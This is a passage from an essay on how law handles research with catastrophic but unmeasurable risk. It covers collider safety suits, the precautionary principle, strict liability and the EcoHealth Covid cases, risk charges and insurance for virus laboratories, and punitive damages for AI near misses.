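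Checking the arithmetic behind a prediction won't reveal a false assumption. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American physicists assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would take no part in the reaction. It did, and the explosion was three times as powerful as they had predicted. Fallout killed a member of a Japanese fishing crew outside the official danger zone.

Johnson uses error rates in published research to suggest that the chance of a mistake in the collider's safety assessment might be 1 in 10 or 1 in 100. But an experiment can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed, just as a theorem can be true even if a proof of it is bad, so these figures are not the chance of a disaster. The overall risk depends just as much on how likely disaster would be if the argument failed. Nobody can measure that, so the formula can show why a tiny estimate doesn't settle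 the matter, but it can't produce a reliable estimate of the risk. In the example above, a critic who replaced 1 in 10,000 with 1 in 10 would raise the expected harm from 800 deaths to 800,000 without discovering anything about the collider.

### What the courts decided

In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued the US Department of Energy and others in a federal court in Hawaii, seeking to delay the collider until a further safety review was done. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of "major Federal actions". The court dismissed *Sancho v. Department of Energy* that September. The United States had helped pay for the collider but did not control it, so the judge found that there was no major federal action and that the court had no jurisdiction.

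The federal appeals court for the western states upheld the dismissal in 2010 for a different reason. It held that Wagner lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue, because a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. The court added that even if this fear were an injury, an environmental report by the American government could not have caused or prevented the destruction of the Earth, because CERN controlled the machine.

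Neither court decided whether the collider was safe. The first ruling concerned the limits of American authority, a problem similar to that of Cambridge's council, which could not control research in Belmont. The requirement of a credible threat, which has a wider effect, protects researchers from lawsuits based on the doomsday argument. But before an unprecedented accident happens, a person who fears it has little evidence to offer.

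American courts have sometimes considered the size of such a risk. In 1997 opponents of the Cassini space probe, which carried 32.8 kilograms of plutonium, asked a court in Hawaii to stop the launch. According to Johnson, the judge used estimates of the costs and probabilities in refusing the request. One objection to this approach is that the estimates might be wrong.

It is also difficult to sue over an experiment that a US agency runs itself. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, explains that the Federal Tort Claims Act provides only for damages, which would be useless if the experiment destroyed the world, and exempts decisions that agencies have discretion to make. The Administrative Procedure Act contains almost nothing about the dangers of an agency's own experiments. Agencies therefore judge for themselves how much risk is acceptable.

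Johnson's main example is a smaller collider near New York, which the Department of Energy's Brookhaven laboratory started up in 2000. Critics feared that it might create a particle of "strange matter" that would gradually convert the whole planet into strange matter. The laboratory's expert panel used several arguments, one of which showed only that the risk was no more than 1 in 10,000. The panel wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error". The true risk could have been far lower, but a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected harm of 800,000 deaths. Johnson points out that particle physicists will not announce a new particle until the probability of getting such a result by chance is below about 1 in 3.5 million.

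### How judges could review such risks

Johnson wants judges to be able to stop an experiment even if they cannot know the probability of disaster. He thinks they should not dismiss a case on the grounds that the calculated risk is tiny, at least when millions of lives are at stake, and he sees no excuse for refusing to decide. Judges already assess car accidents and falls without precise probabilities. When an experiment might cause a catastrophe, he proposes that they examine how far they can trust the people who say it is safe.

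He suggests that judges consider five things, most of which they can investigate without a physics degree. The first is whether the underlying theory is new or changing quickly. The second is whether the work could contain errors, which is more likely when it uses novel models and many layers of assumptions. The third is whether the organisation's culture encourages people to ignore warnings, as NASA's did before it lost two space shuttles. The last two are whether the assessors have a stake in the result and whether anyone might have lied.

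Fouchier's calculation would do badly on some of these tests. He was assessing his own laboratory, he disclosed a patent related to flu research, and his result depends on a long series of assumptions. A judge could reasonably refuse to rely on his figure of 33 billion years without choosing a replacement.

The tests are less helpful for deciding what to do next. Almost every experiment at the frontier of science involves new theory, complex calculations and experts who want it to succeed. Johnson intends researchers to win some of these cases, but he does not say how much doubt should stop them, and physicists can't always remove the doubt before running an experiment. Observing Hawking radiation would have strengthened the case for the collider, but the collider was one of the few machines that might have produced it. Judges should examine the critics as carefully as the researchers, since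 people can exaggerate a danger out of ambition or loyalty to a cause.

### Versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle might provide the missing rule. It is a family of very different rules for acting against a serious threat before anyone has proved that the threat exists.

The mildest well-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This fits easily with the harm principle when applied to research, because Mill already allows society to act on a risk of damage. Under this version, a laboratory could not claim immunity from regulation just because its critics had not proved their estimates. But officials can't tell whether a measure is cost-effective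 without some idea of the probability of catastrophe, so this version doesn't settle how strict they should be.

A stronger version of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead. A group of scientists and activists endorsed it in the Wingspread Statement of 1998, and Stich's assurance principle is very similar. This version would stop the ferret experiments until someone produced a better estimate than Fouchier's. Without some limit, it would also stop the chemist, who can't prove that her next compound is safe.

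One possible limit is to require assurance only after critics have described a specific way the disaster could happen that is consistent with current science. Johnson draws a similar line in discussing a physicist's joke that the collider had a minuscule chance of producing dragons. The joke relied on quantum mechanics giving almost any event some probability. The black hole argument was different because published theories predicted that this particular machine might make black holes. The limit would protect the chemist and exclude Pascal's jealous God, but it would also exclude real dangers that nobody has thought of.

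The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because regulation creates risks of its own. This is essentially Stich's reply to the doomsday argument. It is convincing against a ban on all virology, which could leave the world defenceless in the next natural pandemic, but much weaker against a ban on one type of experiment, which gives up only that work's marginal benefit. Lipsitch and Inglesby observe that the money spent on such experiments could pay for safer research or better vaccines. Defenders of the ban still have to show that these alternatives are nearly as good, which Fouchier would deny.

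The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a version of the precautionary principle based on the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He accepts the rule only when the threats are realistic and there are no reliable probabilities. People must also care little about what they could gain beyond the safe option's guaranteed result, and the other options must have unacceptable worst outcomes. These conditions might apply to a collider if the public cares little about particle physics, though physicists care a great deal. They do not apply to research that might prevent a pandemic, because people have a great deal to gain from it and giving it up might also end in catastrophe.

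The assurance principle is the most useful supplement to the harm principle if officials apply it only to specific, scientifically plausible catastrophes and compare each experiment with safer ways of getting the same benefit. Officials could suspend the ferret experiments, rather than ban them permanently, while assessors with no stake in the work estimated how often accidents go unnoticed. They could then allow the experiments whose benefits outweighed the risk, even under the highest estimate that survived this review. This would delay some harmless research, and people might die because its discoveries came too late. But the fisherman would have a better reason to accept the remaining risk than Fouchier's word that an outbreak would happen less than once in 33 billion years.

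## Does tort law treat research as an abnormally dangerous activity?

A court that will not stop an experiment in advance may still order compensation if the experiment causes harm. Tort law, the part of private law that deals with compensation for injuries, usually makes people pay only for harm they cause through carelessness. For a few dangerous activities it imposes strict liability, which means people must pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. For example, a firm that blasts rock with dynamite beside a village must pay for any windows it breaks, however careful its workers were.

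Strict liability looks well suited to research whose danger nobody can measure. It is milder than a ban because it lets the research go ahead, and it does not require officials to choose between rival estimates of the risk. If Fouchier is right about how safe his work is, a duty to pay for an outbreak should worry him little. But a judge must first decide that the research is an abnormally dangerous activity, the modern American term for activities that carry strict liability. When families of people who had died of Covid-19 asked for such a ruling in New York, the judges refused.

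### From a flooded mine to a six-factor test

In 1860 water from a reservoir that contractors had built for John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, burst through disused mine shafts under the site and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. Although only the contractors had been careless about the shafts, the House of Lords made Rylands pay in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). The judges approved the rule that anyone who brings onto his land something "likely to do mischief if it escapes, must keep it in at his peril", though Lord Cairns confined it to "non-natural" uses of land.

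A virus in a laboratory freezer seems to fit those words exactly. In *Weller v. Foot and Mouth Disease Research Institute* (1966), an English judge decided the case on the assumption that a virus had escaped from the institute and infected cattle nearby. He accepted that the institute owed a duty of care to the cattle's owners, but held that it owed none to the plaintiffs, who were auctioneers who had lost business when the authorities closed the local markets. *Rylands* did not help the auctioneers either, because they had no interest in any land that the virus had reached.

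American tort law is mostly state law, and judges often rely on the Restatements, summaries of it by a private body of lawyers and scholars called the American Law Institute. Section 520 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1977) lists six factors for deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

- a high degree of risk of some harm to others
- the likelihood that the harm will be great
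- the inability of reasonable care to eliminate the risk
- how far the activity is from being common
- whether it is unsuited to the place where it happens
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community

New York's courts use this list, and no single factor decides a case.

Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) has a shorter test. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a "foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm" even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. The activity's location and its value to the community are no longer separate factors.

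### Why careful people might have to pay

George Fletcher set out his idea of reciprocal risk in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). He argued that victims should receive compensation when the risk that injured them was greater than, and different in kind from, any risk they imposed in return. If an aeroplane falls on a house, the aeroplane's owner should pay without proof of carelessness, because the householder posed no similar danger to the aeroplane. If two aeroplanes collide in the air, each has endangered the other, so the injured must prove negligence.

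The fisherman who lives an ocean away from a virus laboratory is in the same position as the householder. Fletcher also separates who should bear the cost of an accident from whether the activity is worthwhile. On his view, a laboratory would owe the fisherman compensation even if its research saved far more people than it killed.

In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner gave an economic reason for strict liability. When care cannot remove a danger, strict liability gives people a reason to move the activity, change it or do less of it. The case concerned a chemical company that had sent a tank car of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, through a rail yard near Chicago. Some of it leaked, the authorities evacuated nearly 3,000 people, and the railway had to spend almost a million dollars on the clean-up. The railway wanted the company to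 pay whether or not it had been careless. Posner refused to apply strict liability because he found no reason to think that careful handling would have failed to prevent the leak, and he considered the threat of a negligence suit sufficient for accidents that care can prevent.

Suppose an experiment is worth $2 million to a laboratory but, even with every reasonable precaution, causes $3 million of expected harm to outsiders. Under negligence law, a laboratory that takes those precautions pays for none of the harm, so it runs the experiment. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $3 million, so it cancels the experiment or looks for a safer way to do it.

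This incentive can be too strong for research, because a laboratory rarely earns the full value of its discoveries. If the same experiment also brought $5 million of expected benefits to strangers, cancelling it would make society worse off, but strict liability would make the laboratory pay for the harm without compensating it for those benefits. A public grant could make up the difference. Fletcher's and Posner's arguments also depend on the laboratory's ability to pay, which is doubtful after a pandemic.

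### The six factors in a virus laboratory

Suppose a laboratory makes influenza strains more transmissible, and an infected worker starts a pandemic although everyone followed sensible procedures. Even by Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, the chance of this in a given year is at most 1 in 1,000. A judge who takes "a high degree of risk" to mean a high probability would count that in the laboratory's favour. But the Restatement's official comments allow an activity to be considered abnormally dangerous even though the harm is comparatively unlikely, if the possible harm is great enough, as with a nuclear explosion. This is close to Feinberg's rule that the graver a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be to justify prohibiting the conduct that risks it.

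The likely size of the harm is easier to establish. Many laboratory infections make only one worker sick, but few of the dangers judges have considered under this doctrine could do as much damage as a pandemic.

The factor that fits such research worst is whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk, because the word "eliminate" directs attention to how unlikely an accident is and away from how many people it would kill. According to the comments, this factor concerns the risk left after all reasonable precautions, even if some extraordinary precaution could remove it. A judge might think that a laboratory with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of starting a pandemic has, for practical purposes, eliminated the danger. That would be sensible if the accident could only break a window, but it is much less sensible when the accident could kill millions of people.

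Whether research is in common usage depends partly on how a judge describes it. Thousands of institutions do biomedical research, but very few make influenza more transmissible. Under the Restatement's comments, an activity is in common usage if most people, or many people in the community, do it, as with driving. Even ordinary virology would fail that test, so this factor should count against the laboratory.

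The suitability of the place is a sensible factor for dynamite, which is much less dangerous in a desert than in a city. A high-containment laboratory is the best place for a dangerous virus, so this factor weighs against calling its research abnormally dangerous. But a pandemic can begin almost anywhere and reach almost anyone, so the suitability of the building does little to protect the fisherman.

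The remaining factor is the work's value to the community, and assessing it requires the same comparison of uncertain benefits and uncertain deaths that has troubled regulators. It is also unclear which community should count. The town around the laboratory might get jobs and vaccines while the fisherman gets neither, and on Fletcher's view, benefits to others don't justify leaving him uncompensated.

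The shorter test in the *Restatement (Third)* avoids the difficulties about place and value. It would suit this kind of research fairly well if judges accepted that a risk can be "highly significant" because the possible loss is enormous, even when its probability is small. A judge who looked only at the probability would reach the same result as before.

### The suits against EcoHealth Alliance

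EcoHealth Alliance was a New York nonprofit that studied diseases that pass between animals and people. From 2014 to 2019 it gave part of its grant money from the National Institutes of Health to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese laboratory that worked on coronaviruses. Several American families alleged that the institute had created the virus behind Covid-19 and let it escape, and that EcoHealth was liable for the resulting deaths and illness.

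Judges dismissed all of these suits before trial, at the stage when a court assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would entitle anyone to compensation.

Susan Heath sued in federal court over the death of her husband, Henry Hurst, in October 2021. A district judge dismissed her case in December 2024. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Heath v. EcoHealth Alliance* (2025), in an order that sets no precedent.

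To win her negligence claim, Heath had to show that EcoHealth owed a duty of care to Hurst in particular. New York courts rarely make one party responsible for another's conduct unless it had actual control over that conduct or a special relationship with the victim. Heath alleged that EcoHealth had no control over the Wuhan institute and no way of knowing how safe its laboratories were. She meant this as evidence of carelessness, but the Second Circuit treated it as a reason to find no duty, because an organisation without control was not in the best position to prevent a leak. The judges also doubted that EcoHealth could have foreseen the harm, and held that foreseeability alone would not have created a duty.

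This reasoning gives funders an incentive not to oversee the research they pay for. A funder that inspects a foreign laboratory and can halt its experiments might acquire a duty to the people at risk, which it probably would not acquire if it only sent money.

The district judge, Jennifer Rochon, had also relied on the number of possible claimants. She compared the case to *Hamilton v. Beretta*, in which New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty to people who were shot, partly because there might be thousands of victims. She reasoned that if EcoHealth owed Hurst a duty, everyone who had lost a loved one to Covid-19 could sue it and other funders of coronavirus research, making them something like the world's insurers.

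State judges had already argued along these lines. In *McKinniss*, a suit by several estates and one living plaintiff, a trial judge in Rockland County dismissed all thirteen claims in September 2023, including battery and breach of warranty. Rochon quoted her observation that the class of possible plaintiffs "would include over 770 million people". The Rockland judge also feared that liability would discourage the research needed to prevent or cure future pandemics.

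In *Vega v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2023), Judge James McCormack of the New York Supreme Court, Nassau County (a trial court, despite its name), cited over 100 million American COVID-19 cases and 1.1 million deaths. He worried that each new strain might start another round of claims, and thought this alone was enough to dismiss the complaint. He wrote that the plaintiffs had the same connection with EcoHealth as "every other person on Earth".

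### Why strict liability failed

A strict liability claim does not require proof of carelessness, so it might have avoided some of these problems. It failed mainly because of how the judges described EcoHealth's activity. In *Golden v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025), the First Department of New York's Appellate Division held that the defendants' own conduct had to be abnormally dangerous, and that the danger of the virus did not settle this. EcoHealth had funded research in a laboratory it did not control. Posner had similarly considered whether shipping acrylonitrile was abnormally dangerous, rather than whether the chemical itself was. Heath's claim was weaker still, because she had not alleged that EcoHealth's money went to gain-of-function experiments.

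On Posner's account, strict liability is meant to influence how much of a dangerous activity takes place. Although it is fair to distinguish funding an experiment from performing it, a major funder may have more control over how much research is done than any virologist. If courts never hold funders liable, a foreign laboratory beyond the reach of American courts might do the work without anyone paying for any resulting harm.

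Some judges also applied the factors to the research. The Second Circuit mentioned the "common usage and value to the community" of biomedical research, a category so broad that it makes experiments on pandemic viruses look as common as studies of arthritis. In *Vega*, McCormack found that preparing vaccines before the next pandemic was worth the risks, although he had held no trial on the size of the risks or benefits.

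All these courts gave weight to the possibility of reducing the risk through reasonable care. The Second Circuit reasoned that Heath, by accusing EcoHealth of poor oversight, had implicitly accepted that care could reduce the danger. This reasoning is not conclusive, because a family could consistently allege that a laboratory was careless and that its work would have been abnormally dangerous even with proper care. Care might cut the annual chance of a leak from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, for example, and the remaining risk could still make the work abnormally dangerous. Heath's real difficulty was that she had pleaded no facts to show how much risk would remain.

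Posner could do without strict liability because the railway could still sue for negligence, but the families suing EcoHealth could not, since the same courts had found that it owed them no duty. Posner also recognised a special case for strict liability when an accident destroys the evidence of its cause, as had happened in a petrol tanker explosion he discussed. An escaped virus might leave just as little evidence. In *Vega*, McCormack acknowledged that nobody knew how the alleged escape had happened, but he counted this against the plaintiffs because they had not shown that it would have happened even with care.

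None of these rulings settled where the virus came from. McCormack's opinion refers to its escape from the Wuhan institute, but at that stage he had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true. The First Department wouldn't even accept without proof that scientists and intelligence agencies disagree about the origin, because it considered the issue too complex to understand without expert guidance.

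The families' attempts to get further review also failed. On 23 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Heath's petition, number 25-740, without ruling on whether the lower court was right (*Order List*, 2026). In *Jenny Golden, etc. v EcoHealth Alliance Inc* (2026), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, dismissed part of the request for another appeal and denied the rest.

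The Rockland County judge refused to reopen her decision in *Matter of McKinniss v EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2024). The families appealed, and in March 2025 the appeals court ruled on two preliminary motions in *McKinniss v Ecohealth Alliance, Inc* (2025). It refused to take judicial notice of the families' additional material or to accept a brief from outsiders who wanted to inform it about pathogen research. The order did not decide the appeal.

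### The argument against a blanket exemption

The rejected brief came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), together with Lipsitch and two other specialists, Alina Chan and Filippa Lentzos. LASST objected to the trial judge's reasoning for rejecting strict liability. She had written that "scientific research" did not pose a high degree of risk to people, that laboratory accidents were rare, and that a laboratory was an appropriate place for such work. LASST took no position on the origin of Covid-19 and did not ask the court to rule for the families.

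LASST feared that later judges would take this to mean that no research could be abnormally dangerous. The sentence about risk is true of most science, but a judge could apply it equally to a study of fruit flies and to an attempt to make a deadly virus airborne. LASST argued in its brief that accidents are more common than people think and that the dangers of some pathogen research almost certainly outweigh its benefits, so courts should examine each project on its facts. It considered this especially important for privately funded laboratories, because the federal policy issued in May 2024 applied only to federally funded research.

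LASST's proposal is narrower than strict liability usually is. It would apply when researchers work on potential pandemic pathogens at an inappropriate biosafety level, meaning with weaker containment than the work requires. But a laboratory that does this has probably been careless already, and a court that recognised a duty could hold it liable for negligence. The hard case for tort law is the laboratory that uses the right containment and still has an accident. LASST's proposal would leave that laboratory out, although Fletcher's argument from fairness and Posner's argument about unavoidable danger both apply to it.

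The Second Circuit listed LASST, Lipsitch and Lentzos as friends of the court in *Heath* but did not discuss their arguments in its order. The published decision in *Golden* contains less about research in general. It rejects liability for "the mere funding of coronavirus research" by people with no control over the laboratory, a narrow point that gives LASST little to object to. A later court remains free to treat the laboratory's own operator differently.

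### More victims and less duty

For the New York judges, a larger number of people injured by the alleged leak was a stronger reason to say that EcoHealth had owed them no duty. In ordinary reasoning about risk, by contrast, an activity that could hurt more people calls for more caution. Feinberg's legislator would restrict it sooner, and Fletcher would see more people bearing a risk they do not impose in return.

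In *Baker v. Saint-Gobain*, a pollution case that Rochon discussed, another federal judge held that manufacturers had a duty not to contaminate the surrounding community's drinking water. Rochon distinguished the case on the ground that the manufacturers had discharged the chemical themselves, while EcoHealth had only funded somebody else. But she and the state judges treated the size of the class as a further reason to find no duty, in addition to the lack of control. That reason could also protect the operator of a laboratory whose leak infected the world, because the victims would not be a manageable group of claimants, as the residents of one poisoned town would be.

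Public nuisance law produced a similar result in *Golden*. A private person can sue over a public nuisance only if she has suffered a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's. Physical injury normally qualifies. The First Department held that infection with a new virus did not qualify, because everyone affected suffered the same kind of harm, though not to the same degree. Under that reasoning, the plaintiffs would have had a better claim if fewer people had caught the disease.

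The judges had reason to worry about the number of claims. A verdict for one family could bankrupt a small organisation and leave nothing for millions of others, and no jury could sensibly assess a separate claim for every infection. These are better reasons to limit liability or pay claims from a common fund than to find no duty at all, because finding no duty removes both the compensation and the incentive for caution.

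Tort law is also narrower than the harm principle. The First Department held that the plaintiffs had to show a specific duty to themselves, not just a "general duty to society." Mill, by contrast, allowed society to act on a definite risk of damage to an individual or to the public. A legislature could therefore rely on the harm principle to restrict an experiment that endangers everyone, even in a state where no victim could sue over it.

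### When the government runs the laboratory

Plaintiffs cannot use strict liability against the US government, one of the largest operators of high-containment laboratories. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), residents of North Carolina claimed that a sonic boom from Air Force planes had damaged their property. They could not show negligence, so they argued that the flights were an ultrahazardous activity, the older name for an abnormally dangerous one. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because nobody can sue the federal government without its permission, and the Federal Tort Claims Act gives that permission only for a "negligent or wrongful act or omission", which the Court held does not include strict liability.

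Liability for the same experiment can therefore depend on who runs it. If a virus escaped from a private company's laboratory despite reasonable care, a state court could at least consider whether the work was abnormally dangerous, but victims of the same kind of escape from a federal laboratory would have no claim under the Act. Federal laboratories are not necessarily safer, as the containment failures at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showed.

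Victims of a careless federal laboratory could try to sue for negligence, but the Act's exemption for discretionary decisions may cover the decision to do the research. American voters can at least complain to Congress about this. The fisherman has no vote and cannot sue under the Act, which excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court held that this exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, even if the careless act took place in the United States.

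## Can liability or insurance work when the loss exceeds anyone's assets?

Suppose a court did hold a private laboratory liable for a pandemic. The laboratory would go bankrupt long before it had paid all the victims, and its managers would know this in advance. A duty to pay for harm makes people careful only if they expect to pay. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed this in the 1980s as the problem of "judgment-proof" people and organisations, those that cannot pay the damages a court could award.

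### A debt no laboratory could pay

If a laboratory has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that would cost the world 10 trillion dollars, the expected cost is 100 million dollars a year. But if the laboratory has assets of 1 billion dollars, it cannot lose more than that. Its own expected loss is 10,000 dollars a year, so the deterrent is 10,000 times too weak.

Suppose a better filter system would cost 1 million dollars a year and cut the risk by 90 per cent. It would prevent 90 million dollars of expected harm a year but save the laboratory only 9,000 dollars in expected damages. A manager who thought only about money would not buy it. The same manager would have no reason to replace a strain that could do 10 trillion dollars of damage with one that could do 10 billion, because either accident would ruin the laboratory. Most managers also care about their staff, their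 reputations and other people's lives, but the law of damages would add little to those motives.

Strict liability does not solve this problem, because it does not increase the laboratory's assets. *Assigning Responsibility Following a Catastrophe* (Pace and Dixon, 2017) warns planners that the most obvious "deep pocket" might no longer exist afterwards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* points out that an infectious release in one country could harm people in several others. It is unclear which country's courts would then decide the case, or whose insurance would pay. An accident that killed everyone would leave no plaintiff and no court, so the prospect of damages would give researchers no incentive to be careful beyond their own wish to stay alive.

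Outsiders can pay for much smaller accidents too. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out at Pirbright in England because of poorly maintained drains. According to Farquhar and colleagues, prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party was negligent. Governments paid for the compulsory slaughter of animals, farmers lost business, and shoppers paid more for food.

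### Charging for the risk in advance

Farquhar and colleagues want to add a charge to the cost of risky research, payable before any accident. Specialists would estimate the expected harm from a project, or from a whole category of similar projects, without estimating the benefits. They would convert expected deaths into money using the value of a statistical life, which governments use to decide how much to spend on preventing one death. The laboratory would include the resulting amount in its grant application.

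The imaginary laboratory would pay a charge of 100 million dollars a year. A study with an ordinary budget of 2 million would then cost 102 million, and most funders would refuse it. Buying the better filters for 1 million would cut the charge by 90 million, to 10 million, and the whole study would cost 13 million.

Farquhar and colleagues prefer this method to weighing risks against benefits directly because the benefits are much harder to estimate. Accident records and models of disease give at least a rough probability of a pandemic, but researchers often cannot list the possible results of their work, partly because the work is meant to discover them. After scientists recreated the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, some critics complained that the promised benefits were vague. The scientists later argued that their work had helped people manage the 2009 flu pandemic. Gryphon Scientific quantified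 the risks of accidents in flu research but described the research's benefits only in words.

Funders are used to assessing vague benefits, since they already choose between proposals on scientific merit. Under the scheme, scientists would still judge the merit, while specialists would estimate the risk and an elected government or its courts would decide how much a death should cost. A price is also more flexible than a ban on a technique, because it lets a funder accept more danger for more important work.

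Under the scheme, the funder still has to compare risks with benefits and decide whether an unpredictable discovery is worth 13 million dollars or 102 million. The scheme also leaves disputes about the probability unresolved. At 10 million dollars a death, Fouchier's estimate for his own flu laboratory implies a charge of about 500,000 dollars a year, even with the highest death toll. The lowest estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby implies 17 billion. A large laboratory could pay the smaller charge without much trouble, but the larger one would end the research. Farquhar and colleagues accept that the estimates will be very uncertain, but argue that explicit numbers at least let people see where they disagree. They add that insurers already price the risks of terrorism and cyberattacks.

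### Insurers and the state

Farquhar and colleagues describe two ways to set the price. One is to make laboratories strictly liable for accidents and require them to insure against the claims. *Effective policy?* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) proposed an early version of this. The other is for a public body to assess the risk and collect a charge.

An insurer loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it has a reason to be accurate that a politician may lack. The insurer that wins a contract by offering the lowest premium is often the one that has underestimated the risk most, but insurers know about this "winner's curse", and Farquhar and colleagues expect them to avoid charging too little. Insurers might also offer lower premiums to laboratories with safer equipment, which would give engineers a reason to invent it. Insurance can make a laboratory less careful, since somebody else will pay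 for the damage. A large excess, the part of each claim that the laboratory pays, would reduce this effect.

But an insurer can also go bankrupt. If it could pay out at most 100 billion dollars, its expected loss from the imaginary laboratory would be 1 million dollars a year, and it would have no financial reason to charge for the other 99 million. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a pandemic could ruin even the largest reinsurers, the companies that insure other insurers. They suggest an explicit cap on liability, with regulators managing the most extreme risks, and think a large enough cap would make laboratories suitably cautious. That seems optimistic for this laboratory, because even with a cap of 1 trillion dollars, the premium would cover only a tenth of the expected harm.

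A public charge avoids this weakness because its size does not depend on what anyone could pay after a disaster. The laboratory owes 100 million dollars every year, whether or not anything escapes, and will run out of money within ten years unless it finds a funder or reduces the risk. The government can charge even for a risk of extinction, since it collects the money before any disaster. It can also charge for harm that no court could trace to a particular laboratory.

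A charge set by officials has other faults. Laboratories can lobby for a lower figure, and the officials lose no money by agreeing. If only a few countries impose the charge, some research may move to countries with weaker rules, though Farquhar and colleagues think many scientists will want to stay at leading laboratories. They suggest that top journals could require proof of insurance before publishing certain kinds of work. Research institutions would also object to the expense. Farquhar and colleagues reply that these institutions already receive a hidden subsidy, because the public bears the losses from their accidents. A government could raise research budgets by the amount it expects to collect. Science as a whole would then lose no funding, but dangerous projects would still cost more than safe ones.

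### What nuclear power did

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers did not want to cover reactors, because an accident could cost more than they could pay and the market was too small to justify modelling the risk. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which, according to Farquhar and colleagues, made private nuclear plant operators strictly liable and required them to buy as much insurance as the market offered.

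Congress has amended the scheme several times, and by 2017 the scheme required the operators to pay jointly for more than 10 billion dollars of damage beyond what each one's own insurance covered. Such a pool is far larger than any single operator's policy, and it gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety. The public also knows in advance where the money will come from.

But the operators do not have to set the money aside before an accident. Farquhar and colleagues warn that the whole industry therefore carries a large uninsured risk, and that operators may take too many risks if the law protects them from all costs above what private insurers will cover. They suggest catastrophe bonds as a possible improvement. Investors pay for these bonds at the start and lose their money if the disaster happens, so the money is available when victims need it.

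Virus laboratories would find a pool much harder to maintain. If the 14 laboratories doing this kind of flu research in 2017 shared a bill for 10 billion dollars, each would owe more than 700 million, most of what the imaginary laboratory owns. The pool's expected payment would be 100,000 dollars a year, ten times what the laboratory would expect to pay alone but still only a thousandth of the pandemic's expected cost. The pandemic might also ruin the other laboratories, or the investors, just when they had to pay.

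### Penalties for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could pay compensation. He proposes that courts award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a smaller harm associated with a catastrophic risk. The aim, according to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is to make companies expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that this would work poorly if a catastrophe is likely to come without smaller accidents first. He also concedes, in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that companies might learn to prevent the small accidents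 without making the large one much less likely. He therefore wants the damages to depend heavily on how closely the two risks are linked.

Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, still considered existing American law inadequate in October. His wider framework includes compulsory insurance, which may be hard to buy. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four government measures to build up the market. For *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) questioned 24 US experts about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure, in three rounds in early 2025. The experts were not very optimistic about most of the measures. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives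 for finding and disclosing risks highest, and mandatory standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on who may do the work lowest. They became more sceptical about the feasibility of most measures as the study went on.

A court could apply Weil's idea to a virus laboratory by treating an infected worker as a near miss. Lipsitch and Inglesby's accident records suggest that a laboratory has such an infection about once every 500 years. If each one cost the imaginary laboratory its entire 1 billion dollars, it would expect to pay 2 million dollars a year. That is 200 times the deterrent from ordinary damages, but only a fiftieth of the expected harm. The laboratory would pay for all of the expected harm only if infections happened once every ten years.

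A penalty of that size would also give the laboratory a very strong reason to hide an infection. This could make a pandemic more likely, since doctors can isolate an infected worker only if they know about her. Farquhar and colleagues worry about the same effect under their own scheme, and suggest that public assessors could disregard a laboratory's recent accidents, or that the law could forbid insurers to raise premiums after one. Either measure would encourage honesty but weaken the reward for safety. Weil's proposal would strengthen that reward but discourage honesty, so a court that followed it would need to punish concealment much more severely than the accident itself.

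All these schemes assume that laboratories respond to financial threats. Farquhar and colleagues cite evidence that liability has improved safety at work and in medicine, as well as risk management in nonprofits and government agencies. But most accidents in those settings are common enough for an organisation to learn from its own lawsuits, whereas a laboratory might never face a claim over a pandemic. In another RAND study, *How Does and Should Tort Liability Affect High-Consequence Life Sciences Research?* (2026), Anderson, Epstein and colleagues treat tort liability as one tool for reducing the risks of both accidents and deliberate misuse, but note that little is known about the incentives it creates in the life sciences, or about whether those incentives change what researchers do. A government that used liability alone would therefore be relying on an effect that nobody has measured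 well.

### Does payment make the risk permissible?

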